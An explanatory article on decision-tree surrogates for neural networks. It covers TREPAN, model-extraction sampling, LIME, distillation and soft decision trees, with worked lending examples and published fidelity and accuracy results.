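# Explaining neural networks by simplification: decision-tree surrogates, their fidelity, and their place in XAI taxonomies

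## Neural networks, decision trees and simpler stand-in models

A neural network is a computer model that learns from examples to turn inputs, such as the facts in a loan application, into outputs, such as a decision to lend. Networks often predict better than models that people can read, but their users cannot see the reasons for a prediction. One remedy is to build a simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates the trained network, and to study the surrogate instead. Since the 1990s, researchers have often used a decision tree, which is a branching series of short tests, as the surrogate. This practice is part of explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make clear to people how machine-learning models work. The usefulness of a surrogate tree depends on how closely it can copy the network while remaining readable, and on whether copying the network's answers explains them.

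### What a network computes

A multi-layer network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each input unit holds a number for one feature of the case, such as income. Hidden units sit between the inputs and the outputs, and every connection between units has a weight, a number that training adjusts. A hidden unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the results together with a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, writes the sum for unit $i$ as

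$$net_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + \theta_i$$

where $a_j$ is the value coming from unit $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two units and $\theta_i$ is the bias. A common curve is the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-net_i})$, which squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a lender's network receives an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.2, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and one hidden unit has weights of 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.5. The unit computes 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which the logistic function turns into about 0.75. The next layer combines this value with those of the other hidden units, and so on up to the output units, one for "approve" and one for "refuse". The larger output determines the class.

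Anyone who has a neural network's weights can list all its operations and parameters. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) observe in *Explaining Explanations* that such a list is a complete explanation of the network, but nobody can use it. Their example is ResNet, a popular image classifier, which has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture.

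Size is only one reason neural networks are hard to interpret. Craven points out that the effect of one feature may depend on the values of others (debt might count heavily at a low income and hardly at all at a high one), so no weight has a meaning on its own. Hidden units also tend to represent concepts jointly, so a concept that a person would recognise may correspond to a pattern across many units, while each unit takes part in many patterns. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, add that the middle layers are the hardest to interpret. One can find out what makes a unit in the first hidden layer respond, and how a unit in the last affects the output, but for units in between, both causes and effects are hard to describe in meaningful terms. They thought it wise to give up on explaining a network's decisions through its individual hidden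 units. Gilpin and colleagues, however, describe work by others that matches single units to visual concepts such as objects and textures.

### What a decision tree shows

A decision tree for the same lender might look like this:

```
Is yearly income at least 30,000?
├── no:   refuse
└── yes:  Is existing debt at most 10,000?
          ├── yes:  approve
          └── no:   refuse
```

Each question is a node, and the test at a node is called a split because it divides the cases that arrive there. The three endpoints are leaves, and each leaf holds an answer. The depth of the tree is the largest number of tests between the top and a leaf, which is two here. Every path from top to leaf is an if-then rule, such as "if income is at least 30,000 and debt is at most 10,000, then approve". An applicant with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 15,000 ends at "refuse", and the path shows both the reason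 and that a debt of 10,000 or less would have changed the answer.

Programs can learn such trees from examples. C4.5, a widely used one, starts at the top of the tree, tries many possible tests on the training examples and keeps the one that best separates the classes. It then divides the examples by the outcome of that test and repeats the process within each group. Afterwards it prunes branches that seem to fit chance patterns in the data. Each node near the bottom of the tree receives only a small fraction of the examples, so the program has little evidence for choosing a test there. Frosst and Hinton give this as a reason why trees usually predict new cases less well than deep networks do. Because of this lower accuracy, a lender might not simply use a tree from the start.

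Not every decision tree is readable. In the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) call a model simulatable if a person can think it through as a whole, and they exclude systems with too many rules, however simple each rule is. They also distinguish transparent models, which people can understand as they stand, from post-hoc explanation, which starts from a finished model that people cannot understand. A small tree learned directly from lending records is transparent by design, but the same tree built to imitate a lender's neural network is a post-hoc explanation of that network.

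Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use "explanation by simplification" for techniques that build a new model based on the trained model being explained. The new model should be simpler but function similarly and perform about as well.

### Building the surrogate

The analyst first chooses a set of inputs, which can be the network's training data or new data, as teaching slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024) note. The analyst then runs the network on every input, records its outputs, and fits a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to those outputs as if they were the right answers. Before interpreting the simpler model, the analyst checks how often it agrees with the network, preferably on inputs not used to fit it.

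Building a surrogate tree requires little special software. In *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, the central steps take a few lines of code: train a network, collect its predicted classes, and fit a tree of depth three or less to those classes. An ordinary tree-learning program fits the tree, using the network's predictions in place of the original labels.

That column affects what the tree learns. Suppose an applicant with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 5,000 received a loan and never repaid it. In hindsight the right answer was "refuse", but the network's output was "approve". This case pushes a tree trained on true labels towards refusing similar applicants, and a tree trained on the network's labels towards approving them. The second tree therefore describes the network, while the first is a competing model. Ba and Caruana note in *Do Deep Nets Really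 Need to be Deep?* that a perfect mimic makes exactly the same mistakes as the model it copies. This is useful for explanation, because a surrogate that corrected the network's errors would hide what readers most need to find.

Making a surrogate agree more closely with the original model tends to make it harder to read. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) treats designing a surrogate as minimising the sum of two penalties, one for departing from the original model on a stated set of inputs and one for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of its rules. A weight on the complexity penalty determines how much agreement to give up for a simpler surrogate. No formula can supply that weight, because it depends on who will read the surrogate.

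This method needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to give the network inputs and see its outputs. TREPAN, the tree-growing algorithm Craven and Shavlik introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, works this way, and they note that it could also extract trees from other opaque models. Other methods use the network's weights and hidden units, which can save a great deal of computation. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that uses a network's internal structure to turn it into a tree in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). This is faster than the best earlier algorithms for learning trees from data or queries. The result depends on the assumption that the network's internal values encode the tree's paths in a simple, linear form. The algorithm also requires the weights,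 which an outside auditor of a lender may never get.

### Fidelity and accuracy

A surrogate tree can be scored on both accuracy and fidelity. Craven and Shavlik define accuracy as the percentage of test examples that a model classifies correctly, and fidelity as the percentage on which the tree's classification agrees with the network's, whether or not the network is correct.

Their experiment on 303 heart-disease records measured both scores. The networks were right on 84.5% of test cases. The trees that TREPAN extracted agreed with the networks on 94.1% and were right on 81.8%, while trees that C4.5 learned from the true labels were right on only 71.0%. That gap reflects more than the difference in labels, because TREPAN also used more elaborate tests and queried the network about extra, artificial cases.

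Fidelity limits accuracy, because a tree's accuracy can differ from the network's by at most the share of cases on which the two disagree. The network was 84.5% accurate and the tree disagreed with it on 5.9% of cases, so the tree's accuracy had to lie between 78.6% and 90.4%. If the network had been only 60% accurate, a tree with the same fidelity would also have been a poor predictor, with an accuracy of at most 65.9%.

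Even a small disagreement with the network can make a surrogate a worse predictor, depending on where it occurs. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied regression networks, which predict a number rather than a class, and found surrogates that matched the network closely but lost its predictive advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates did worse than linear models trained directly on the data. High fidelity therefore does not show that a surrogate predicts well, or that its rules describe real outcomes. If a faithful tree shows that debts above 10,000 lead to refusal, a lender can learn from it how the network treats those applicants, but not whether they would repay.

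### The whole model or one prediction

A global surrogate imitates the network across all the inputs of interest, while a local surrogate does so only near one case and so can be much simpler. The global surrogate offers an overview, but *Context-Adaptive Inference* warns that it may smooth away regions where the original model behaves differently.

The best-known local method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. To explain how a model classified a text, LIME makes many altered copies of the text by deleting words at random and records the model's output for each copy. It gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original. It then fits a linear model, a weighted sum, that uses only a handful of words. The general form of the method is

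$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the model to explain, $x$ is the case, and $g$ is a candidate surrogate from a family $G$ of readable models. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on inputs near $x$, where $\pi_x$ defines nearness, and $\Omega$ measures the complexity of $g$. For a diagnosis of flu, the output might be a short list in which sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

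Ribeiro and colleagues also tried LIME on a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on examples kept out of training. LIME's explanation for one post included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's reliance on such words was not apparent from its accuracy score, but it was visible in the surrogate, which reproduced the classifier's flaws.

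A surrogate can match the network poorly even within one neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a linear surrogate fails where the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained. In the experiments of *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), the fidelity of linear surrogates fell fastest as the networks grew more complex, and that of ordinary decision trees also fell. Local surrogates also have limited coverage. Frosst and Hinton object that every new region of interest needs a new surrogate.

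Older work uses "global" and "local" in another sense. Craven calls a method global if it describes a network's outputs directly in terms of its inputs, and local if it extracts rules for individual hidden and output units and then combines them.

### From compression to explanation

Some of the technique behind surrogates came from engineers who wanted models that needed less computation and weren't trying to interpret them. In *Model Compression*, Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) trained small, fast models to stand in for large ensembles, which are groups of models that pool their predictions. The small models were meant for settings such as hearing aids, where computing power is scarce. According to Ba and Caruana, the small networks often matched the accuracy of the ensembles with a thousandth of the parameters.

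Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed the idea under the name distillation. Their small model learns from the large model's probabilities for all the classes, and not only from its final choice. The probabilities of wrong answers carry information: a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of passing for a carrot. To bring out such differences, they divide the large model's raw scores $z_i$ by a "temperature" $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

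$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A higher $T$ spreads the probability more evenly. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another trial, the small network's training data contained no 3s, but after a correction to a single bias it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

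The compressed model was still a neural network, which took less computation to run but was hardly easier to understand. Craven's thesis had extracted trees to make networks understandable ten years before *Model Compression*. Frosst and Hinton joined the two lines of work in 2017 by distilling a network into a tree, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Global Surrogates*, a catalogue page, now lists distillation among techniques of explanation. As in compression, Frosst and Hinton's tree replaces the network and makes the predictions itself, with some loss of accuracy, so its paths are the actual grounds for each decision. When the network stays in use and the tree only describes it, a path through the tree gives the grounds for the tree's answer but does not show whether the network reached the same answer on similar grounds.

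## Growing a tree from the network's answers

An ordinary tree-learning program can fit a surrogate to the network's answers on the training data, but the lower tests are then based on few records, as in any tree. If each test splits the records in half, only about nine of 300 remain after five tests. Improving a tree of the real world would require collecting more cases, but because a surrogate describes the network, its builder can generate as many new inputs as necessary for any part of the tree and run the network on them.

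Craven notes that few real problems are small enough to run the network on every possible input. One of Craven's test problems uses DNA sequences with 57 positions and four possible bases at each, which allows about 2 × 10³⁴ sequences. The analyst therefore has to choose which inputs to try, and the methods below differ mostly in how they choose.

### How TREPAN works

TREPAN, short for "trees parroting networks", takes a trained network and the data used to train it. It replaces each training example's label with the network's answer and starts from a tree with a single leaf. It then repeatedly picks a leaf, gathers enough labelled inputs there, chooses a test, and turns the leaf into a node with two new leaves.

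A new input is useful at a node only if it would reach that node, so it must satisfy every test on the path from the top. In the lender's tree, all queries below the "yes" branch of the first test need an income of at least 30,000. TREPAN draws a value for each feature from a model of that feature's distribution in the training data, restricted to the values the path allows. For a feature with a few separate values, the model is simply how often each value occurs. For a continuous feature, TREPAN centres a narrow bell curve on every training value and averages the curves:

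$$f(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\;e^{-\frac{(x-\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $\mu_j$ is the feature's value in example $j$, and the width $\sigma$ is $1/\sqrt{m}$. The network then labels each new input. In their first experiments, Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases, real and invented combined, before TREPAN could choose a test. In his thesis, Craven raised the minimum to 10,000 for every node, including leaves. A tree with 31 internal nodes, the limit in the thesis, could need about 600,000 queries. Answering them takes little computing if the network runs on the analyst's own computer, but might be expensive if it is behind a paid service.

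Because TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a very low income with a very large mortgage. When a statistical test shows that the feature distributions at a node differ from those higher in the tree, TREPAN re-estimates them from the training examples that reach the node, which partly corrects the problem.

TREPAN can use m-of-n tests, which list n conditions and pass any input that meets at least m of them. For example, 2-of-{income at least 30,000, debt at most 10,000, owns a home} passes any applicant who meets at least two of the three conditions. Writing the same rule with single-feature tests would take several nodes. To build an m-of-n test, TREPAN starts with the best single-condition test and tries adding another condition, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. It keeps a change if the new test separates the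 network's answers better.

These tests make sampling harder because an input can pass them in more than one way. In Craven's example, $x_1$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ is true half the time. The path requires $x_1 > 0.4$ and at least one of $x_1 < 0.6$ and $x_2$ = true. Given $x_1 > 0.4$, the two alternatives have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. TREPAN therefore enforces the first with probability 2/5 or the second with probability 3/5, and does not require the other. This only approximates the correct distribution, since $x_2$ is true in 80% of queries but in 75% of inputs that satisfy the path.

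To decide which leaf to expand next, TREPAN scores each leaf $n$ by

$$f(n)=\text{reach}(n)\times\bigl(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\bigr)$$

where reach is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is measured on those inputs alone. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and agrees on 95% of them scores 0.02. One that receives only 10% but agrees on 70% scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first. Most tree-learning programs finish one branch before they begin another, which does no harm if they grow the whole tree. TREPAN expects to stop early, so it makes the most valuable splits first.

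A leaf becomes final when nearly all inputs that reach it seem to get the same answer. TREPAN keeps querying until it sees a different answer or has seen

$$m_L=\frac{z_\alpha^2\,(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

identical ones, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated share of exceptions, $\alpha$ is the tolerated risk of being wrong about that share, and $z_\alpha$ is the matching cut-off of the normal distribution. With both tolerances at 5%, as in the first experiments, 52 identical answers are enough. The user also sets a limit on the number of internal nodes, which was 15 in those experiments. In the thesis, TREPAN sets some data aside, measures fidelity on them after each expansion, and returns the tree that scored best. Last, it merges neighbouring leaves that give the same answer.

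### What the experiments found

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease (303 records), recognising promoters in DNA (468), finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins (20,000), and inferring US Congress members' party from their votes (435). Promoters are DNA sequences where the reading of a gene begins. The networks had at most one hidden layer, of up to 40 units. C4.5 learned from the true labels. The table gives averages over repeated splits into training and test data.

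| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 internal nodes | TREPAN internal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

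On the protein-coding problem, TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's with a fifteenth of the nodes. But node counts understate the size of TREPAN's trees, since one m-of-n test can hold many conditions. Measured by conditions, its protein-coding trees were still much smaller than C4.5's (36 against 155), but its heart-disease trees were slightly larger and its promoter trees about twice as large. The promoter trees also had the lowest fidelity, disagreeing with the network on one case in seven, and they were not significantly more accurate than C4.5's. Craven's explanation is that the promoter networks give weight to many of the 57 positions, which a small tree cannot do.

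In his thesis, Craven removed parts of TREPAN one at a time to find out which ones mattered. He used the same four problems and two more: placing the stress in English words and diagnosing faults in telephone lines.

Without the invented inputs, fidelity fell on heart disease, promoters and word stress. It hardly changed on voting or on protein coding, where 20,000 real examples left little for queries to add. On the telephone problem, it rose from 89.3% to over 95%, because the features there depend strongly on one another and TREPAN, which draws them separately, had been fitting its trees to misleading combinations. Sampling all possible inputs evenly, with no model of the data, gave even lower fidelity on that problem and also lowered it on heart disease and word stress. Extra queries therefore help mainly when real examples are scarce and the invented ones are realistic.

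Two of TREPAN's refinements made little difference. Re-estimating distributions at each node gave almost the same fidelity as estimating them once, and expanding the best leaf first did about as well as growing the tree level by level, though it gave the user a finer choice of sizes. The m-of-n tests mattered more, raising fidelity on most problems for a given number of nodes. A promoter tree with a single such test matched the network better than much larger trees of single-feature tests. But m-of-n tests also made the trees harder to read. The promoter trees in the thesis averaged about 105 conditions, against 7 for C4.5. In the doctoral thesis *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, Dancey (2008) kept TREPAN's sampling method for an algorithm called ExTree but went back to ordinary tests, which are easier to read.

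Craven also applied TREPAN to a network that other researchers had trained to control lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. A tree with four internal nodes agreed with the network on 89% to 92% of decisions to stop or continue, depending on the traffic pattern. They disagreed mostly when the network rated the two actions almost equally.

### Sampling from a mixture

Two decades later, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) returned to the problem in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, with a different model of the inputs and a proof about the resulting tree. Each split in their trees is axis-aligned, meaning it tests a single feature, such as "debt is at most 10,000".

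Their algorithm starts by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs. This treats the data as coming from several groups, each with its own share of the cases and its own bell curve for every feature. Features vary independently within a group, but the groups can differ in several features at once, so the mixture can capture some of the links between features that are lost when each feature is modeled separately.

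With single-feature tests, the path to a node gives each feature at most a lower limit $s_i$ and an upper limit $t_i$. The algorithm can therefore sample exactly within those limits. It first works out how much of each group $j$ lies inside them:

$$w_j=\phi_j\prod_i \Pr\bigl[s_i\le X_{ji}\le t_i\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the group's share of all cases, and $X_{ji}$ is a value of feature $i$ drawn from the group's bell curve. Each probability therefore follows from that curve's mean and spread. The algorithm then picks a group in proportion to these amounts and draws each feature from that group's bell curve, cut off at the limits.

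Suppose 70% of a lender's applicants belong to a group with a mean income of 20,000 and a spread of 10,000, and the other 30% to a group with a mean of 60,000 and a spread of 15,000. In the poorer group, 16% earn more than 30,000, and in the richer group 98% do, which is 11% and 29% of all applicants. At the node for incomes above 30,000, the algorithm therefore draws about 27% of its queries from the poorer group and 73% from the richer.

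Breiman and Shang's 1996 born-again tree method, which replaces a group of trees with a single tree, obtains new inputs for a node by rejection sampling. It draws from the whole distribution and discards any input that does not reach the node. If one input in a thousand reaches the node, collecting a thousand useful examples takes about a million draws. Bastani and colleagues ran the method using their own mixture distribution and found that it still could not collect many new examples deep in the tree. Its trees had lower fidelity than those from their own method at every size they tried, both on a model of diabetes risk and on a program that balances a pole on a cart.

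### Choosing one split by hand

To choose a test, Bastani and colleagues measure how mixed the network's answers are at a node. If $C$ is the set of conditions on the path and $f$ is the network, the weighted Gini impurity is

$$H(f,C)=\Bigl(1-\sum_{y}\Pr[f(x)=y\mid C]^2\Bigr)\cdot\Pr[C]$$

It is zero when all inputs at the node get the same answer. The gain of splitting node $N$ on feature $i$ at threshold $t$ is the drop in impurity:

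$$G(i,t)=H(f,C_N)-H\bigl(f,C_N\wedge(x_i\le t)\bigr)-H\bigl(f,C_N\wedge(x_i>t)\bigr)$$

For each leaf, the algorithm picks the feature and threshold with the largest gain, and it always expands the leaf whose best split gains the most. Since the gain formula includes $\Pr[C]$, leaves that many inputs reach have an advantage, much as in TREPAN's score.

Take the node for incomes above 30,000, which 40% of the lender's applicants reach, and suppose the network gives these answers to ten invented applicants:

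| Income (thousands) | 32 | 35 | 38 | 41 | 45 | 48 | 52 | 58 | 66 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debt (thousands)** | 4 | 12 | 7 | 15 | 9 | 11 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 6 |
| **Answer** | approve | refuse | approve | refuse | approve | refuse | approve | approve | refuse | approve |

Six approvals and four refusals give an impurity of (1 − 0.6² − 0.4²) × 0.4 = 0.192. The test "debt is at most 10,000" sends five applicants each way. All five with low debt get approval, so their impurity is zero. Of the five with higher debt, one gets approval and four get refusals, for an impurity of (1 − 0.2² − 0.8²) × 0.2 = 0.064. The gain is 0.192 − 0.064 = 0.128. The test "income is at most 50,000" gains only 0.012, and no threshold on income gains more than about 0.014, so the algorithm chooses the debt test.

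Now suppose the program had only three of these applicants, all from the training data, with incomes of 35,000, 52,000 and 58,000. The network refused the first and approved the other two, so a test on income would separate them perfectly and no single test on debt would. The program would choose income, and its rule would agree with the network on six of the ten applicants, while the rule based on debt agrees on nine. Even ten queries are very few; Bastani and colleagues used 1,000 samples per estimate for the diabetes model and 200 for the pole.

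### What the convergence theorem promises

With unlimited queries, the algorithm could calculate every gain exactly. Bastani and colleagues call the tree it would then build the exact greedy tree, $T^*$. Their theorem says that the tree $\hat T$ grown from $n$ samples at each step approaches $T^*$. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an $n$ large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

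$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal P}\bigl[\hat T(x)=T^*(x)\bigr]\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the fitted distribution of inputs. The proof assumes that $\mathcal P$ has a continuous, bounded density on a limited range, and that no two splits tie for the largest gain.

The argument starts at the top node, which every input reaches in both trees, and works down. With enough samples, the estimated gains at that node come close to the exact ones. Because only one split is best, the algorithm cannot choose a threshold far from the right one once the estimates are close enough. The remaining error in the threshold sends only a small share of inputs down the wrong branch, so nearly the same inputs reach the next node in both trees, and the same argument applies there.

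The theorem shows that more queries can remove the error caused by having too few examples. It does not give the number of queries needed or guarantee that $\hat T$ approaches the network. If $T^*$ agrees with the network on 80% of inputs, more queries will bring $\hat T$'s agreement towards 80%, but no higher. This agreement is measured on inputs drawn from $\mathcal P$, which may differ from those the network receives in use.

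$T^*$ may not be the best tree of its size either, because a greedy algorithm looks only one split ahead. For example, a network might approve applicants when exactly one of their income and debt is above its median. If the two vary independently, a tree with three tests can copy this network perfectly. But no single test on income or debt separates approvals from refusals at all, so every first split has a gain of zero, and the algorithm stops with one leaf that matches the network half the time. The theorem's assumptions exclude such an exact tie, but the example shows how a greedy choice can miss a good tree. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that finding an optimal tree is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on all large problems. Practical programs are therefore greedy, although faster computers have encouraged exact algorithms in recent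 years, and these could also produce better surrogates.

### How much the extra queries add

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those of CART, another standard tree-learning program. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), a shorter workshop paper by the same researchers, explains that CART received the training inputs labelled with the model's answers and that both kinds of tree had 31 nodes. Both methods therefore copied the same model, and they differed mainly in that only Bastani's sampled new inputs. The results for neural networks follow; the wine figures come from the workshop paper.

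| Data set | Examples | Measure of fidelity | Extracted tree | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | F1 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Wine origin | 178 | F1 | 0.913 | 0.905 |
| Car fuel economy | 398 | squared error | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | 382 | squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |

The F1 score is 1 when the tree reproduces the network's classifications exactly, and it falls when the tree misses positives or produces false ones. The squared error is the average squared difference between the tree's numerical prediction and the network's, so lower is better.

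The extracted trees did slightly better every time. The gain in F1 ranged from 0.007 to 0.033, and squared error fell by 8% for fuel economy and 16% for student grades. The figures in the main paper are medians over 20 random divisions of the data, with no measure of spread, so a gap of 0.007 means little alone. The consistency is better evidence, since the new method beat CART in all twelve comparisons in the main paper, which also covered random forests (groups of trees that vote) and control programs. On the diabetes and pole-balancing problems, sampling helped larger trees most, as one would expect if the problem arises deep in the tree. All the data sets in the table are small, with a few dozen features at most, and the results provide little evidence about networks that process images or text.

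### Other queries and other uses

ANN-DT (Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws, 1999) instead creates new inputs by interpolating from the training data, so it makes no assumptions about how the features are distributed. Staying close to real cases should help when features depend on one another, as in Craven's telephone problem, but it also leaves the tree with little information about unusual inputs. In three case studies, ANN-DT compared favourably with CART.

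ANN-DT could also handle networks that output a number. Dancey points out that each of its leaves predicts a single average, so the tree approximates a smooth curve in steps. Dancey's alternative puts a linear formula in each leaf. One version matched the network more closely than M5, which learns the same kind of tree directly from the data, on all five data sets in that part of the thesis.

Besides black-box access, all these methods need real inputs, usually the training data, from which to generate realistic new ones. An outside auditor may have neither the data nor permission to make thousands of queries.

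Someone with enough access can also use queries to copy a model without its owner's consent. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) compares such attacks on decision trees and random forests, but not on neural networks. The attacker receives counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would change the model's answer and therefore give information about where its answers change. Attackers who knew the settings used to train the target generally copied it no better than those who used default settings. The paper cites a similar finding from 2020 about knowing a neural network's architecture. These findings suggest that an analyst with only black-box access loses little by not knowing how the model was set up.

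Present-day tools such as *ReasonX* still use invented inputs. ReasonX answers a user's questions by reasoning over a tree, which can be fitted to synthetic, plausible data, including data generated around a single case. Each leaf has its own fidelity, an estimate of how likely the original model is to give the same answer there. A user can then see, for example, that one rule matches the model on nearly every input it covers and another on only two-thirds. ReasonX assumes that the tree has high fidelity but does not ensure it, and its conclusions about the tree apply to the model only if that assumption holds.

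## Soft decision trees and networks trained to fit a tree

Extra queries help a program choose better tests, but the tree's size and the kind of test it uses still limit how closely it can match the network. Researchers have tried to narrow the remaining gap by making the tree more flexible and by training the network so that a small tree fits it. A more flexible tree is harder to read, and a network trained to suit a tree may lose accuracy.

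### Inside a soft decision tree

An input that takes a wrong turn near the top of an ordinary tree cannot recover, as Li, Song and colleagues (2022) point out in a survey of models that combine networks and trees. In the soft decision tree that Frosst and Hinton distil from a network, every input goes down both branches, with probabilities that add up to one. The probability of going right at node $i$ is

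$$p_i(\mathbf{x})=\sigma\bigl(\beta(\mathbf{x}\mathbf{w}_i+b_i)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of input values, $\mathbf{w}_i$ holds one weight for each input, $b_i$ is a bias, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each node therefore does the same calculation as a hidden unit in a network. Frosst and Hinton call the node's weights a filter. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the node comes to an all-or-nothing test.

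Each leaf $\ell$ assigns every class $k$ a probability $Q^\ell_k$ that does not depend on the input. The probability $P^\ell(\mathbf{x})$ of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along the path to it.

Suppose the lender's soft tree has three nodes and four leaves, with $\beta = 1$, and an applicant has a scaled income of 0.6 and a scaled debt of 0.2. The top node has weights of 4 and −2 and a bias of −1, so its sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1.0 and the applicant goes right with probability 0.73. The node on the right has weights of 1 and −5 and a bias of 1.2, so its sum is 0.8 and the probability of going right again is 0.69. The node on the left has weights of 2 and −6 and a bias of −1, so its sum is −1.0 and the probability of going right from there is 0.27.

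| Path | Probability of the path | Leaf's probability of "approve" | Leaf's cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.70 |
| left, right | 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| right, left | 0.73 × 0.31 = 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| right, right | 0.73 × 0.69 = 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

The tree's prediction can be either the average of all four leaves, weighted by their path probabilities, which gives "approve" a probability of 0.59, or the distribution at the most probable leaf alone, which gives 0.95. Frosst and Hinton found averaging very slightly more accurate, but explaining the average requires every filter in the tree. They use the most probable leaf so that the filters along one path explain the prediction. In this example, that path has only half the probability. With $\beta = 5$ it would have 98%, and the average would rise to 0.93, close to the single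 leaf's 0.95.

### Training all the nodes at once

The branch probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can train the tree. This is the standard method for training networks, and it repeatedly shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. The analyst fixes the size of the tree in advance, and training then adjusts all the nodes and leaves together, whereas a greedy program settles one split at a time. For one input, the loss to minimise is

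$$L(\mathbf{x})=-\sum_{\ell}P^{\ell}(\mathbf{x})\sum_k T_k\log Q_k^{\ell}$$

where $T_k$ is the target probability of class $k$, which comes from the network's output. For each leaf, the inner sum with its minus sign is the cross-entropy, which is large when the leaf gives little probability to the classes the target favours. (The formula in Frosst and Hinton's paper has another logarithm around the outer sum. That sum is negative and so has no logarithm; the version above follows their description in words.)

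If the network gives the applicant a 0.9 probability of approval, the leaves have the cross-entropies in the last column of the table, and the loss is about 1.02. Gradient descent can reduce the loss by changing the filters so that similar applicants are more likely to reach the right-hand leaf. It can also move that leaf's probability of approval from 0.95 towards 0.9.

Training can stall when a node sends nearly every input the same way. The logistic curve is almost flat there, so the gradient is close to zero and the node stops learning. Frosst and Hinton add a penalty that keeps both branches in use:

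$$C=-\lambda\sum_i\bigl[0.5\log\alpha_i+0.5\log(1-\alpha_i)\bigr]$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the average share of the inputs at node $i$ that go right, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.69λ for an even split and 2.31λ for a node that sends 99% of its inputs one way. Its strength halves with each level of depth because an even split may be wrong near the leaves, for example where a node has to separate two digits and one is much more common there.

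### What the soft tree gains and loses

Frosst and Hinton used trees of depth 8 on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The table gives test accuracy for MNIST and two other data sets. One consists of Connect 4 positions, where the task is to predict the result of the game, and the other consists of numerical descriptions of capital letters.

| Data set | Tree trained on true labels | Tree trained with the network's outputs | Network |
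|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect 4 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

On MNIST, training on the network's outputs closed about half the accuracy gap between the tree and the network, though the tree still made four times as many errors. On the letters dataset, it closed only about a sixth of the gap. The MNIST targets mixed the network's predictions with the true labels, so the tree learned partly from the labels and did not only copy the network.

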